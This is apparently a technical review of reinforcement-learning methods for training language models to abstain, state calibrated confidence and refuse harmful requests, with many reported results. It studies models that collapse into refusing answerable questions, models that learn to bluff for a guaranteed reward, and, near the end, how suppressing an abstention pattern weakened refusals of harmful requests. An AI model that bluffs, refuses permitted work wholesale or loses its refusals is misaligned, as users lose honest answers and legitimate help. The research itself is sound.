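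Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, makes the reward for abstaining depend on the rest of the group. A right answer always gets +1 and a wrong answer always gets −1. An abstention gets −1 if any answer in the group is right, and +1 if none is.

The break-even point now depends on how often the model abstains. An abstention pays only if all the other answers fail. A right answer also turns the group's abstentions from +1 to −1, which lowers the mean it competes against. Working through both effects for mean-centered groups of eight, attempting wins when

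p/(1 − p) > (1 − q)⁶

where q is the chance that a sampled response, including any abstentions, is right. If the model almost never abstains, q equals p and the break-even point is about 20%. If it almost always abstains, q is close to zero and the break-even point returns to 50%. The reward therefore tolerates long shots only while the model is still trying them.

This gives a reason for KARL's two stages. The first stage uses a right-or-wrong reward for some questions, which gives abstaining no advantage over guessing, and the new reward for the rest. The second stage uses the new reward for every question. Like the generous phase in the logic task, the first stage raises the success rate before abstaining becomes attractive.

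On NaturalQuestions, KARL's Llama model answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% for the model trained with the fixed reward. KARL did better even on right minus wrong answers, the score the fixed reward is meant to maximize, with 26.0 points to 23.4. But a developer who weighs a wrong answer more than 1.5 times as heavily as a right one would prefer the fixed-reward model.

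Wei and colleagues instead tried to label in advance the questions the model couldn't answer. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and rewarded abstaining on the questions the model never got right. This lowered the model's score on CRAG, measured as right minus wrong answers, from 37.2 to 32.7 points, perhaps because the labels became outdated as the model learned.

They also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the model has probability p of being right, an attempt earns 2p − 1 on average. With abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, attempting therefore beats abstaining only when p is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. The model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions, and was wrong on 26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8%. They conclude that zero is the best setting, but they judged the models by right answers minus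 wrong ones, which favors that setting because it also scores an abstention as zero.

### Harsher penalties

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested a wider range of penalties in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They used Dr. GRPO, so the mean-centered rule applies directly. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, mainly on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth.

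With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, it was wrong on fewer than 2%. It abstained on most of the hard puzzles but only about a tenth of the easy ones, so it came much closer than the GSM8K model to applying Chow's threshold to each question.

With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but on only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering permanently. The model trained without a penalty was about 85% accurate, which implies a break-even penalty of about 5.7. A penalty of 10 would then be moderately above break-even and 20 far above it, though the true break-even differs between easy and hard puzzles.

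Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the temporary abstention as the model learning where to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that the remaining attempts improved just in time, as they did in the runs the pair checked. Assigning rewards at random instead of using the puzzle grader could distinguish the two explanations.

On competition mathematics, a four-billion-parameter model did not collapse at a penalty of 10. Its wrong answers fell from 11.4% without a penalty to 2.75%, and it abstained on 34% of the problems. When it answered, it was right 95.8% of the time, above the 90.9% that the penalty requires.

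### Why a collapsed model does not recover

A model can collapse into abstention even when the reward favors a mixture of answering and abstaining. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error. The mean-centered rule then favors attempts when the success rate is above c. They trained a small neural network on a maze task using RLOO at several values of c. The network stopped using the fallback when c was 0.1 and used only the fallback when c was 0.3 or higher. With c at 0.4, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model learned to abstain on all its math training problems.

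In another experiment, a language model learned to play Minesweeper, where the fallback is to finish without hitting a mine or clearing the board. When trained using RLOO with c, the reward for the fallback, set to 0.5, the model always took the fallback and earned 0.5 per game. With another training method and the same rewards, it won 77.4% of games and lost 6.0%, averaging about 0.86 per game, so RLOO had settled on the fallback even though playing to win could earn more.

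Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left on outcomes other than the fallback, so a model that nearly always falls back gets almost no push to try again. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but the penalty's pull back toward that model shrinks by the same factor, according to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026).

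The alternative method, GracefulRL, maximizes a different quantity for each question:

(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log P(not wrong)

The first term gets very steep as right answers disappear, which keeps pressure on the model to attempt the question. Chow's threshold still applies in one direction, since the model should always attempt a question with a success rate above c. Below c, the model should still attempt the question some of the time. If the success rate is fixed and the model can choose only how often to try, the best policy raises the attempt rate until the chance of a wrong answer reaches 1 − c. With c at 0.8, the model should attempt even a very unpromising question often enough to be wrong up to a fifth of the time.

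Arora and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics with several values of c and paired each value with an instruction about how cautious to be. On AIME problems, switching from the boldest instruction to the most cautious cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

The guarantee of continued pressure holds for the exact gradient, but training estimates that gradient from a limited group of answers. If every answer in the group falls back, GracefulRL gives them all the same weight, so subtracting the group's mean leaves zero. Recovery still requires at least one attempt in the group, which may be why larger groups helped in the maze, especially when c was high.

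## How does dividing by the group's spread change the price of a wrong answer?

Chow's threshold is based on the assumption that a penalty of λ weighs λ times as much as the reward for a right answer. This is true when advantages are only mean-centered. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which grows with the penalty. In many groups, the larger spread exactly cancels the larger penalty, so the advantages stay the same.

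### One answer among abstentions

Suppose one rollout in a group of G gives an answer and earns R, while the others abstain and earn 0. The group's mean is R/G and its standard deviation is |R| × √(G − 1)/G. The answer's standardized advantage is therefore

(R − R/G) ÷ (|R| × √(G − 1)/G) = ±√(G − 1)

with a plus sign for a right answer and a minus sign for a wrong one. The size of R has canceled out. The same thing happens when a single rollout abstains and the others are all right or all wrong. In groups of eight:

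| Group | Penalty | Mean-centered advantage of the odd one out | Standardized advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer, seven abstentions | 1 | −0.875 | −2.65 |
| One wrong answer, seven abstentions | 9 | −7.875 | −2.65 |
| One abstention, seven wrong answers | 1 | +0.875 | +2.65 |
| One abstention, seven wrong answers | 9 | +7.875 | +2.65 |
| One abstention, seven right answers | any | −0.875 | −2.65 |

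He, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that this holds for every group with only two different rewards, because the standardized advantages depend on how many rollouts got each reward, not on how far apart the rewards are. The penalty can matter only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and even there its effect is limited. In a group with one right answer, one wrong answer and six abstentions, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 lowers the wrong answer's advantage only from −2 to −2.63. The right answer's advantage drops from +2 to +0.66, and each abstention's rises from 0 to +0.33. In He and colleagues' training runs, groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer over time.

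### An effective penalty of one

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, work out what this does to the threshold. Suppose the model seldom answers a question, and is right with probability p when it does. Nearly every group is then either silent or contains a single answer. That answer's average advantage is

p × √(G − 1) − (1 − p) × √(G − 1) = (2p − 1) × √(G − 1)

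which is positive whenever p is above one half. The designer's penalty has dropped out, and the model learns as if every wrong answer cost 1.

With a penalty of 4.5, Chow's threshold is 4.5/5.5, or 0.82. A model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.65 points per answer on average, so it should abstain. In groups of eight, however, its rare answers get an average standardized advantage of +1.06, so training makes them more common. The same happens on every question with a success rate between 0.50 and 0.82. A penalty below 1 causes the opposite mistake. With a penalty of 0.5, answering raises the expected score when the success rate is above one third, but training discourages rare answers whenever the rate is below one half.

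The threshold also moves when abstentions are rare. With a penalty of 4.5 and one abstention in a group of eight, the break-even success rate is about 0.71. Most of the shift comes from groups where the other seven answers are all correct. There, the abstention gets the full advantage of −2.65, although it gave up only one point of reward, less than a quarter of the penalty for a wrong answer.

A penalty of 1 is the only value that standardizing leaves unchanged. At that penalty, right and wrong answers are equally far from the reward for abstaining, so by symmetry the threshold stays at one half for any mix of answers and abstentions. This is why the *TruthRL* reward fit Chow's rule fairly well in the earlier comparison, even though both teams that tested it divided by the spread.

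### Why group size sets the abstention rate

For questions between the two thresholds, whether the model learns to answer more or less depends on how often it already answers. If groups usually contain several answers, many include both right and wrong ones alongside abstentions, so the size of the penalty matters and the model learns to answer less. Once most groups contain at most one answer, the effective penalty falls to 1 and the model learns to answer more. The answer rate settles where these two effects balance. Che and colleagues show that in large groups this rate is proportional to 1/G.

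Take a question that the model gets right 60% of the time when it answers. With a penalty of 4.5 or more, it should never answer. Averaging the standardized advantages over every possible group gives the following resting points, if training on other questions has no effect:

| Group size | Penalty | Share of rollouts that answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 100% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 8 | 4.5 | 21% |
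| 8 | 9 | 17% |
| 16 | 4.5 | 9% |

Doubling the group size from eight to sixteen cuts the answer rate by more than half, while doubling the penalty cuts it by about a fifth. The penalty has no effect in groups of two, because two rollouts can't have three different rewards.

Che and colleagues tested these predictions on real answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. They kept the model fixed and used answers graded in advance to train only a four-parameter rule for deciding whether to answer. When answers were rare, the push on the rule was the same at different penalties for wrong answers. The answer rate at which this behavior changed fell by a factor of 3.79 when the group size grew from 64 to 256, close to the predicted factor of 4.

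DAPO's filter, which replaces silent groups with newly sampled ones, does not restore the penalty. The groups it keeps still contain mostly two rewards. Nor does it change how far training moves per rollout. If the model answers once in a thousand rollouts, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions. The filter makes each average step about 125 times larger, but it also has to sample about 125 times as many rollouts. A penalty for drifting from the starting model applies once per step, so relative to the number of rollouts the filter weakens it by the same factor. (DAPO itself leaves that penalty out.)

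### Penalties stated in the prompt

A fixed penalty suits only one level of risk. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to train one model for every level. Each prompt included a randomly drawn confidence threshold t, and the penalty for a wrong answer was t/(1 − t), which makes Chow's threshold equal to t. After training, the model's abstention and error rates were about the same regardless of the threshold in the prompt.

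He and colleagues reproduced this failure with GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, then trained the model with a method that subtracts the group's mean without dividing by its spread. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% threshold in the strictest prompt. When they put the division back, the abstention curves for different thresholds nearly overlapped again. This is the most direct evidence from a full language model that dividing by the spread erases the penalty.

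Removing the division was necessary but not sufficient. The penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1, so without the division, examples with high thresholds can dominate an update. In one run with this penalty, the abstention rate fluctuated sharply. Multiplying every reward by 1 − t keeps the penalty below 1 without moving the threshold. But a model trained with that scaling from the start also failed to distinguish the thresholds, so He and colleagues phase the scaling in gradually.

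### When the sure payoff goes to a bluff

Dividing by the spread also changes how a bluff that always earns b compares with an honest attempt that earns r if it passes a check. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated the effect for their two-level logic task. They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 training problems, measured how often the model's attempts passed on each problem, and averaged over every possible group of eight answers.

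With mean-centered advantages and the same bluffing rate on every problem, training switches from favoring the bluff to favoring the attempt at pr/b = 1, as their rule predicts. With standardized advantages, it switches at about r = b, or pr/b = 0.77 for this model, because of the same cancellation. In one of their runs, a bluff received a reward of 0.6 and a valid attempt 0.621. In a group of one bluff and seven valid attempts, the bluff's mean-centered advantage is only −0.018, but its standardized advantage is −2.65. Because the model solves some problems nearly every time, such groups are common enough to outweigh those in which attempts fail.

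That run had a pr/b of 0.80, a ratio at which every mean-centered run with the checker collapsed into bluffing. The calculation suggests that standard GRPO would have pushed the model toward honest attempts instead. Bottman and Oblomkov did not train with standardized advantages, so this prediction is untested. The calculation also leaves out the carry-over from problems where the bluff's verdict is correct. The new threshold also depends on the group size, the bluffing rate and how unevenly success is spread across problems, so two training sets with the same average success rate can have different thresholds.

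In this task and in the abstention example with a penalty of 4.5, dividing by the spread favors a risky attempt over a guaranteed reward. This helps honesty if the guaranteed reward is for bluffing, but harms it if the reward is for saying "I don't know".

### Collapse without the division

Dividing by the spread does not cause the collapse into universal abstention described earlier. Bottman and Oblomkov's math model collapsed with mean-centered advantages, and RLOO, which doesn't divide by the spread, collapsed just as GRPO did in Arora and colleagues' maze.

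Che and colleagues trace the collapse to three conditions, and in their mathematical model removing any one of them prevents it:

- Answering every question loses score on average, because the model's average accuracy is below Chow's threshold.
- The questions share one decision rule with a limited range, so learning to abstain on unpromising questions also lowers the answer rate on promising ones.
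- Abstaining is an action that the model samples during training.

Write h for the probability of answering a question and v for its log-odds, with v₀ as the value before training. If a penalty of strength β discourages drift from the starting model, the average mean-centered push on v is proportional to

h(1 − h) × [(1 + λ)p − λ − β(v − v₀)]

If each question had its own v, the terms in brackets would balance separately for each question, and with a small β the model would follow Chow's rule. With a shared rule, the many questions on which answering lowers the expected reward can make the model less likely to answer the few on which it raises it. As noted earlier, the effect of the reward and the pull back toward the starting model both weaken as h(1 − h) shrinks.

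The pull eventually balances the push, but far too late to help. Suppose the model starts out answering 88% of the time, an answer loses 0.3 points on average, and β is 0.01. The two balance only after v has fallen by 30, when the model answers less than once in a trillion rollouts. A bonus for varied output fades in the same way, which fits Arora and colleagues' finding that such a bonus did not help in the maze. A penalty based on how improbable the starting model's behavior has become would measure drift in the opposite direction, and its pull would not fade.

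The collapse is easy to miss in a training log because the average reward starts negative and rises toward zero as the model answers less, which looks like steady improvement.

### The experiments at two scales

Che and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. The model was right only 15% to 35% of the time on 80% of the training questions, and at least 90% of the time on the other 20%. The required accuracy was 82%, so a model that answered everything lost points. They restricted the first token of each response to either answer or refuse, so they could directly read the model's probability of answering. They used RLOO so that the algorithm could not introduce its own bias.

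They then measured the answer rate on 500 held-out questions of the easy kind. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to answer, however, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

Control runs show that the hard questions had taught the model to abstain on the easy ones. These runs used the same questions and random choices, but set the reward advantages on the hard questions to zero. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 at every checkpoint, again in three runs. At the end of the collapsed runs, the measured gradient of the reward was zero and the pull toward the starting model was below 10⁻⁹, whereas the reward gradient in a control run had a magnitude of 108.

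In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter version began more cautiously. Given the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. It too had collapsed by step 10, and it answered about once in 10,000 times for roughly the next 6,000 steps, so a developer who trained for a few hundred steps would have seen only the collapse. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model still abstained on many questions some or all of the time. The theory predicts such a recovery because the shared rule slowly comes to separate questions worth answering from those that aren't, but the time this takes is extremely sensitive to the details.

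These experiments were designed to meet the three conditions. Both models belong to the same family, and they refused by outputting a single designated token. A model that writes "I don't know" after a page of reasoning might behave differently.

### A confidence report instead of an abstention

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

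αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term rewards confidence that matches the true chance of being right. At deployment, the system withholds any answer whose confidence is below the threshold. It withholds nothing during training, so the answer rate cannot fall to zero and every rollout still provides information about correctness.

The correctness reward αY removes the incentive to get hard questions reliably wrong. Without it, a model that reports its confidence accurately receives an average reward of 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.79 at a success rate of 30% but 1 at a success rate of zero. With any α above 1, greater accuracy raises the average reward at every success rate. The experiments used α = 2.

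On the same mixture of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage, the share of questions it would answer at deployment, rose from 47% to 78–81%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in its single run. In these runs, a small linear layer computed the confidence from the model's internal activations, so they don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words. The repair also works best without dividing by the spread, since *AlphaBet* (2026) found that the division worsened the probabilities of forecasting models trained with this kind of score.

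Other teams have successfully trained models to abstain as an action, comparing their methods with RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence, or with a close variant. Arora and colleagues' GracefulRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones on models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Mohamadi and colleagues found that training with a penalty led to higher scores whenever wrong answers were penalized in the scoring. He and colleagues had mixed results, with RLCR ahead on a combined score at 4 billion parameters and their own method ahead at 30 billion. RLCR gives correctness a weight of 1, the borderline value in Che and colleagues' analysis, so none of these comparisons tests their version.

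### Why a penalty of one often works

*TruthRL* and *TIAR* (2026) both reduced wrong answers with a penalty of 1 without ending in blanket abstention. *TIAR* adjusts the reward for abstaining to the model's estimated accuracy on each question. Che and colleagues see no conflict with their theory, because standardizing doesn't move the threshold at that penalty and a collapse into blanket abstention would require average accuracy below 50%. Curated questions or retrieved documents may have kept the models above that level.

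The same penalty is less safe on harder questions. Che and colleagues note that only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero at the launch of AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark with this scoring rule. The others were wrong more often than right on the questions they answered.

However, low average accuracy does not always lead to a collapse. Mohamadi and colleagues' mathematics model kept answering at a penalty of 10, even though the version trained without a penalty was right only 88.6% of the time, slightly less than that penalty requires. The model may have learned to tell easy problems from hard ones before the pressure to abstain spread.

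## Can group scaling push a model to overstate its confidence?

Dividing by the group's spread can cancel the extra penalty for a serious mistake, as it did for wrong answers grouped with abstentions. Training a model to state probabilities relies on such penalties, because a confident prediction that turns out wrong must lose much more reward than a cautious one.

### Why honest probabilities should earn the most

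Suppose a model must state the probability c that an event will happen, and the true probability is p. A log-likelihood reward pays ln c if the event happens and ln(1 − c) if it doesn't. The average reward is

p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c)

Its slope, p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), is zero only at c = p, so the model scores highest on average by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Another example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better.

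For an event with a 70% chance, a prediction of 70% earns −0.61 on average and a prediction of 99% earns −1.39. The trainer scores every rollout in a group against one recorded outcome, so it doesn't need the true probability. The model can still learn that probability because similar questions turn out "yes" about 70% of the time.

### Overconfidence in two experiments

Bereket and Leskovec tested whether GRPO leads to these honest probabilities. They first simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own rate of "yes" answers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, they used a table that picked one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category.

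They then trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on results from a lab experiment that used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to turn down single genes in cells. The model had to state the chance that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. They tested it on genes that were not in the training data.

The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

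| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, simulation | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without division by the spread | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

Accuracy doesn't reveal the overconfidence because it measures only whether a prediction falls on the right side of 50%. In the simulation, after training, GRPO predicted 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category below it. True rates drawn evenly between 50% and 100% average 75%, so complete overconfidence would produce a calibration error of about 0.24.

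In the simulation, ten updates per batch with very tight clipping gave nearly the same results as a single update without clipping, so clipping did not cause the overconfidence.

### How the division favors overconfidence

Take a group of two rollouts that predict 70% and 99% for an event with a true chance of 70%.

| Outcome | Reward for 70% | Reward for 99% | Spread | Mean-centered advantage of 99% | Standardized advantage of 99% |
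|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens (70% of the time) | −0.36 | −0.01 | 0.17 | +0.17 | +1 |
| Doesn't happen (30%) | −1.20 | −4.61 | 1.70 | −1.70 | −1 |
| Average | −0.61 | −1.39 | | −0.39 | +0.40 |

The bolder prediction gets a slightly higher reward when the event happens and a much lower one when it doesn't, so the rewards have about ten times the spread in the second case. Dividing by the spread gives the small gain and the large loss equal weight, and the gains happen more often. The average standardized advantage is 2p − 1, the same expression that gave rare answers an effective penalty of one.

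In larger groups, the effect depends on how the predictions are distributed. Suppose they all lie close to c. A small change in a prediction then changes the log reward in proportion to 1/c if the event happens and 1/(1 − c) if it doesn't. At 70% these are 1.4 and 3.3, so the rewards vary 2.3 times as much when the event fails to happen. Dividing by the spread shrinks the influence of those outcomes by the same factor, and the model trains as if the odds of the event were

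p/(1 − p) × c/(1 − c)

When p and c are both 70%, the odds are 5.4 to 1, so the target is 84%. Once the predictions reach 84%, the target rises to 93%. For any event more likely than not, the target stays above the predictions until they reach the top of the scale. For events less likely than not, the predictions fall to the bottom in the same way.

Bereket and Leskovec's calculations for groups of 1,000 show this feedback. GRPO's advantages are nearly correct while the model spreads its predictions evenly over the whole scale. Once its predictions settle near 70%, the advantages favor bold predictions too much, and the error grows as the predictions become more extreme.

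The two trained only with the log-likelihood reward, but expected other strictly proper scoring rules to cause the same problem. The odds formula supports this expectation. For stating the true probability to be optimal, the reward's two slopes, weighted by p and 1 − p, must cancel at c = p. The ratio of the slopes is therefore c/(1 − c) for any smooth proper scoring rule, including the Brier score.

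Scaling by the spread of the whole batch would largely avoid the bias, because it would divide expected and surprising outcomes by the same number. Grouping questions by difficulty could bring some of the bias back. Predictions get little reward on a question with a surprising outcome, so a trainer who sorts questions by past reward would tend to put the surprises in their own band, which would have a large spread.

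### Forecasting with larger models

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had already seen signs of the problem in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, where they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Extreme forecasts are sometimes justified, so these shares alone don't measure overconfidence.

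The version without the division had a different fault: some of its answers switched between English and Chinese or broke down into gibberish. After Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such output and 100,000 more training questions, its calibration error was 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the original model and 0.043 for the market.

*AlphaBet* tests this more cleanly on a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters and searched news articles before each forecast. Paired runs differed only in whether they divided by the spread. Whether the reward was the Brier score or the log score, dividing by the spread steadily worsened both scores. The model picked the most likely outcome about as well as before, but its probabilities became too extreme.

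Some of these questions had more than two possible outcomes, and *AlphaBet* proves that in such cases the division doesn't have to cause overconfidence. In a large group, it divides each outcome's weight by the spread of the rewards under that outcome. This sharpens the forecast if likelier outcomes have smaller spreads, but otherwise it can flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. (With a reward for diversity of opinions, the division can shift a model's final mix of answers too, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found.)

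The choice of scoring rule also affects the results. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), a log reward gave the lowest calibration error and a Brier reward gave the best Brier score. Both rewards improved on the untrained model.

### When the reward ignores confidence

Removing group scaling cannot teach calibration if the reward does not depend on stated confidence. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, two rollouts with the same answer get the same reward, even if one claims 60% confidence and the other 99%. No comparison group, whether drawn from the prompt, the batch or the task, can then favor the rollout whose stated confidence is more accurate.

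Training can discourage hedging even when the hedges are well placed. Suppose a group of eight has four right answers, one of them hedged, and four wrong answers, three of them hedged. The mean-centered advantages are +0.5 for each right answer and −0.5 for each wrong one, so the hedged answers total −1 and the confident ones +1. Training therefore makes hedging rarer because most of the hedges accompanied wrong answers.

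*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured the confidence of a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B and a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They asked for the model's confidence only after training. They had removed the division by the spread, apparently in these runs too.

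After training, the model was right 63% of the time on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.37. On six other question sets, it was right 54% of the time, with an error of 0.46. Both errors match the share of wrong answers, as they would if the model reported full confidence in every answer. The error on HotpotQA had been 0.53 before training, but accuracy also rose from 40% to 63%, so the lower error doesn't show that the model had learned to hedge.

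### Adding a reward for calibration

Damani and colleagues propose RLCR, which asks for a confidence c along with each answer and adds a Brier term to the reward:

Y − (Y − c)²

Y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Correctness has less weight than in Che and colleagues' version. The calibration error fell to 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the other sets, and accuracy on HotpotQA was 62%. Prompting the right-or-wrong model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

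A log score would not work as the added term, because a model would earn more for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence (0) than for an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success (−0.31 on average).

The bias from dividing by the spread should be weaker here than in forecasting, because when a group contains both right and wrong answers, the same divisor applies to both. The risk comes from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. At 90% confidence, a small change in confidence affects the reward nine times as much when the answer is wrong as when it is right, and dividing each group's rewards by their own spread removes most of that difference.

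RLCR also gives more weight to accuracy gains on questions the model already answers correctly more often. If the model's stated confidence equals its true success rate p, its average reward is p², so a small increase in p raises the average reward 2p times as much as it would under a right-or-wrong reward. That is a fifth as much at a success rate of 10% and 1.8 times as much at 90%.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this pattern. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and compared RLCR with a GRPO model that they also asked for its confidence. RLCR was less accurate on the AIME problems from 2024 (32.8% against 40.0%) and 2025 (24.1% against 28.3%), but more accurate on three easier benchmarks. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the AIME differences are uncertain.

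Ma and colleagues also explain it as a conflict between the goals of accuracy and calibration. If a model's confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones, training for accuracy also raises its confidence, as in the example with eight hedged and confident answers. But if the model is overconfident, calibrating it requires lowering its confidence.

Their method, DCPO, therefore gives the two parts of a response separate advantages. The advantage for the reasoning and answer depends on correctness, while the one for the confidence depends on its distance from a target. This target combines the answer's own correctness with the share of correct answers in the group. The comparison group therefore affects what level of confidence is treated as honest, as well as supplying the baseline.

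DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy across five math benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for RLCR, and had a slightly lower calibration error (0.128 compared with 0.139). Without the separate advantages, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its calibration error rose to 0.258.

DCPO uses absolute distance, which is not a proper scoring rule. If the target were only the answer's own correctness and a model were right 70% of the time, the average distance at a stated confidence of c would be 0.7(1 − c) + 0.3c, which is smallest at 100% confidence. Including the group's share of right answers in the target helps because that share is already an estimate of the success rate. DCPO still divides by the spread, but the share makes this less risky because it hardly changes from one sample to the next in a large group.

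In practice, a version that used only the answer's own correctness still had a calibration error of 0.138. The model may have been good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, or the roughly 120 training steps may have been too few to push its confidence to the extremes.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, also found a trade-off with RLCR. When they varied the weight of the Brier term for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, calibration and accuracy did not consistently improve together. They instead reward a gap in confidence between more and less promising points in the same chain of reasoning, using a small network that estimates confidence from the model's internal activations.

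### Confidence without a number

He and colleagues train confidence through decisions to answer or abstain. Once they have fully phased in the scaling by 1 − t, where t is the threshold in the prompt, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t. A model with confidence c should answer at every threshold below c. Adding up its rewards over those thresholds gives

cY − c²/2

This is exactly half the RLCR reward. If training drew thresholds evenly from 0 to 1, the two methods would therefore reward the same judgment, expressed as a number in RLCR and as a series of decisions in the method of He et al. The match is only approximate because He et al. drew most thresholds evenly between 0 and 0.9 and set the rest to 0. Their method needs no separate rule to turn a confidence into a decision, but a single response shows only whether the model's confidence passed the stated threshold.

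### From numbers to words

The experiments on scaling all scored numerical probabilities. A word such as "probably" has no fixed value, so scoring it requires a grader that assigns it a probability. If the grader assigns 70% to "probably" and 99% to "certainly" and then applies a log-likelihood reward, the two-rollout example still applies, and standard GRPO reinforces "certainly". If the grader rates only how cautious the answer sounds, without checking the outcome, this mechanism does not apply, because a surprising outcome cannot widen the spread of rewards.

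Training a model's stated confidence may also leave its written analysis of its uncertainty unchanged. RLCR scores only the stated confidence, and in mathematics the analysis stayed generic and often didn't refer to particular steps. Damani and colleagues tried to improve it by first fine-tuning the model on 500 examples with analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Calibration error in mathematics then fell from 0.10 to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%.

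Bereket and Leskovec also caution that a model may make calibrated predictions without reasoning carefully about uncertainty. For example, it could state a well-calibrated 70% after a page of reasoning that sounds certain.

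## What happens to refusals when every answer in a group agrees?

When a model refuses a harmful request in all eight answers, or complies in all eight, the reward has no effect on how the model handles that request. This is common in safety training, because a model tends to treat the same request the same way each time. Groups that contain both refusals and compliant answers therefore determine how the model's refusals change.

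Models refuse requests because of harm and abstain because of a lack of knowledge, but the two behaviors are linked internally. Lim and colleagues used harmless questions, such as ones with false premises, to find a pattern of internal activity that accompanies abstention. Suppressing it made three models abstain less and comply with many harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. The patterns for abstention and refusal overlapped only partly, and removing the overlap did not eliminate the effect. Reinforcement learning that reduces abstention might therefore weaken refusals too, although Lim and colleagues edited the models' activations directly and did not test training.

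### Which groups carry a signal

Suppose a safe answer to a harmful request earns 1 and an unsafe one earns 0. The Qwen3-4B model in *AbstentionOPSD* refused 93.8% of harmful requests before training. If it had that same chance of refusing each request, 60% of groups of eight answers would contain only refusals. If it instead always refused some requests and seldom refused others, even more groups would provide no training signal because all their answers earned the same reward.

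In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, using a judge called Jev that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. When they rounded this probability to a reward of 0 or 1, 92% of the groups on harmful prompts gave no training signal because every answer received the same reward. Using the probability itself lowered the share to 70–75%. However, the rewards in the remaining groups then had a spread of only about 0.06 early in training, compared with 0.41 after rounding. Standard GRPO magnifies such small differences, even if they are noise in the judge's estimates.

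*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) treats prompts on which every answer succeeds or every answer fails as redundant and leaves them out, but they may not stay redundant. If the model began to comply with a request it had always refused, that request would produce mixed groups, which would push the model back toward refusing. A trainer who has permanently dropped the request loses this protection.

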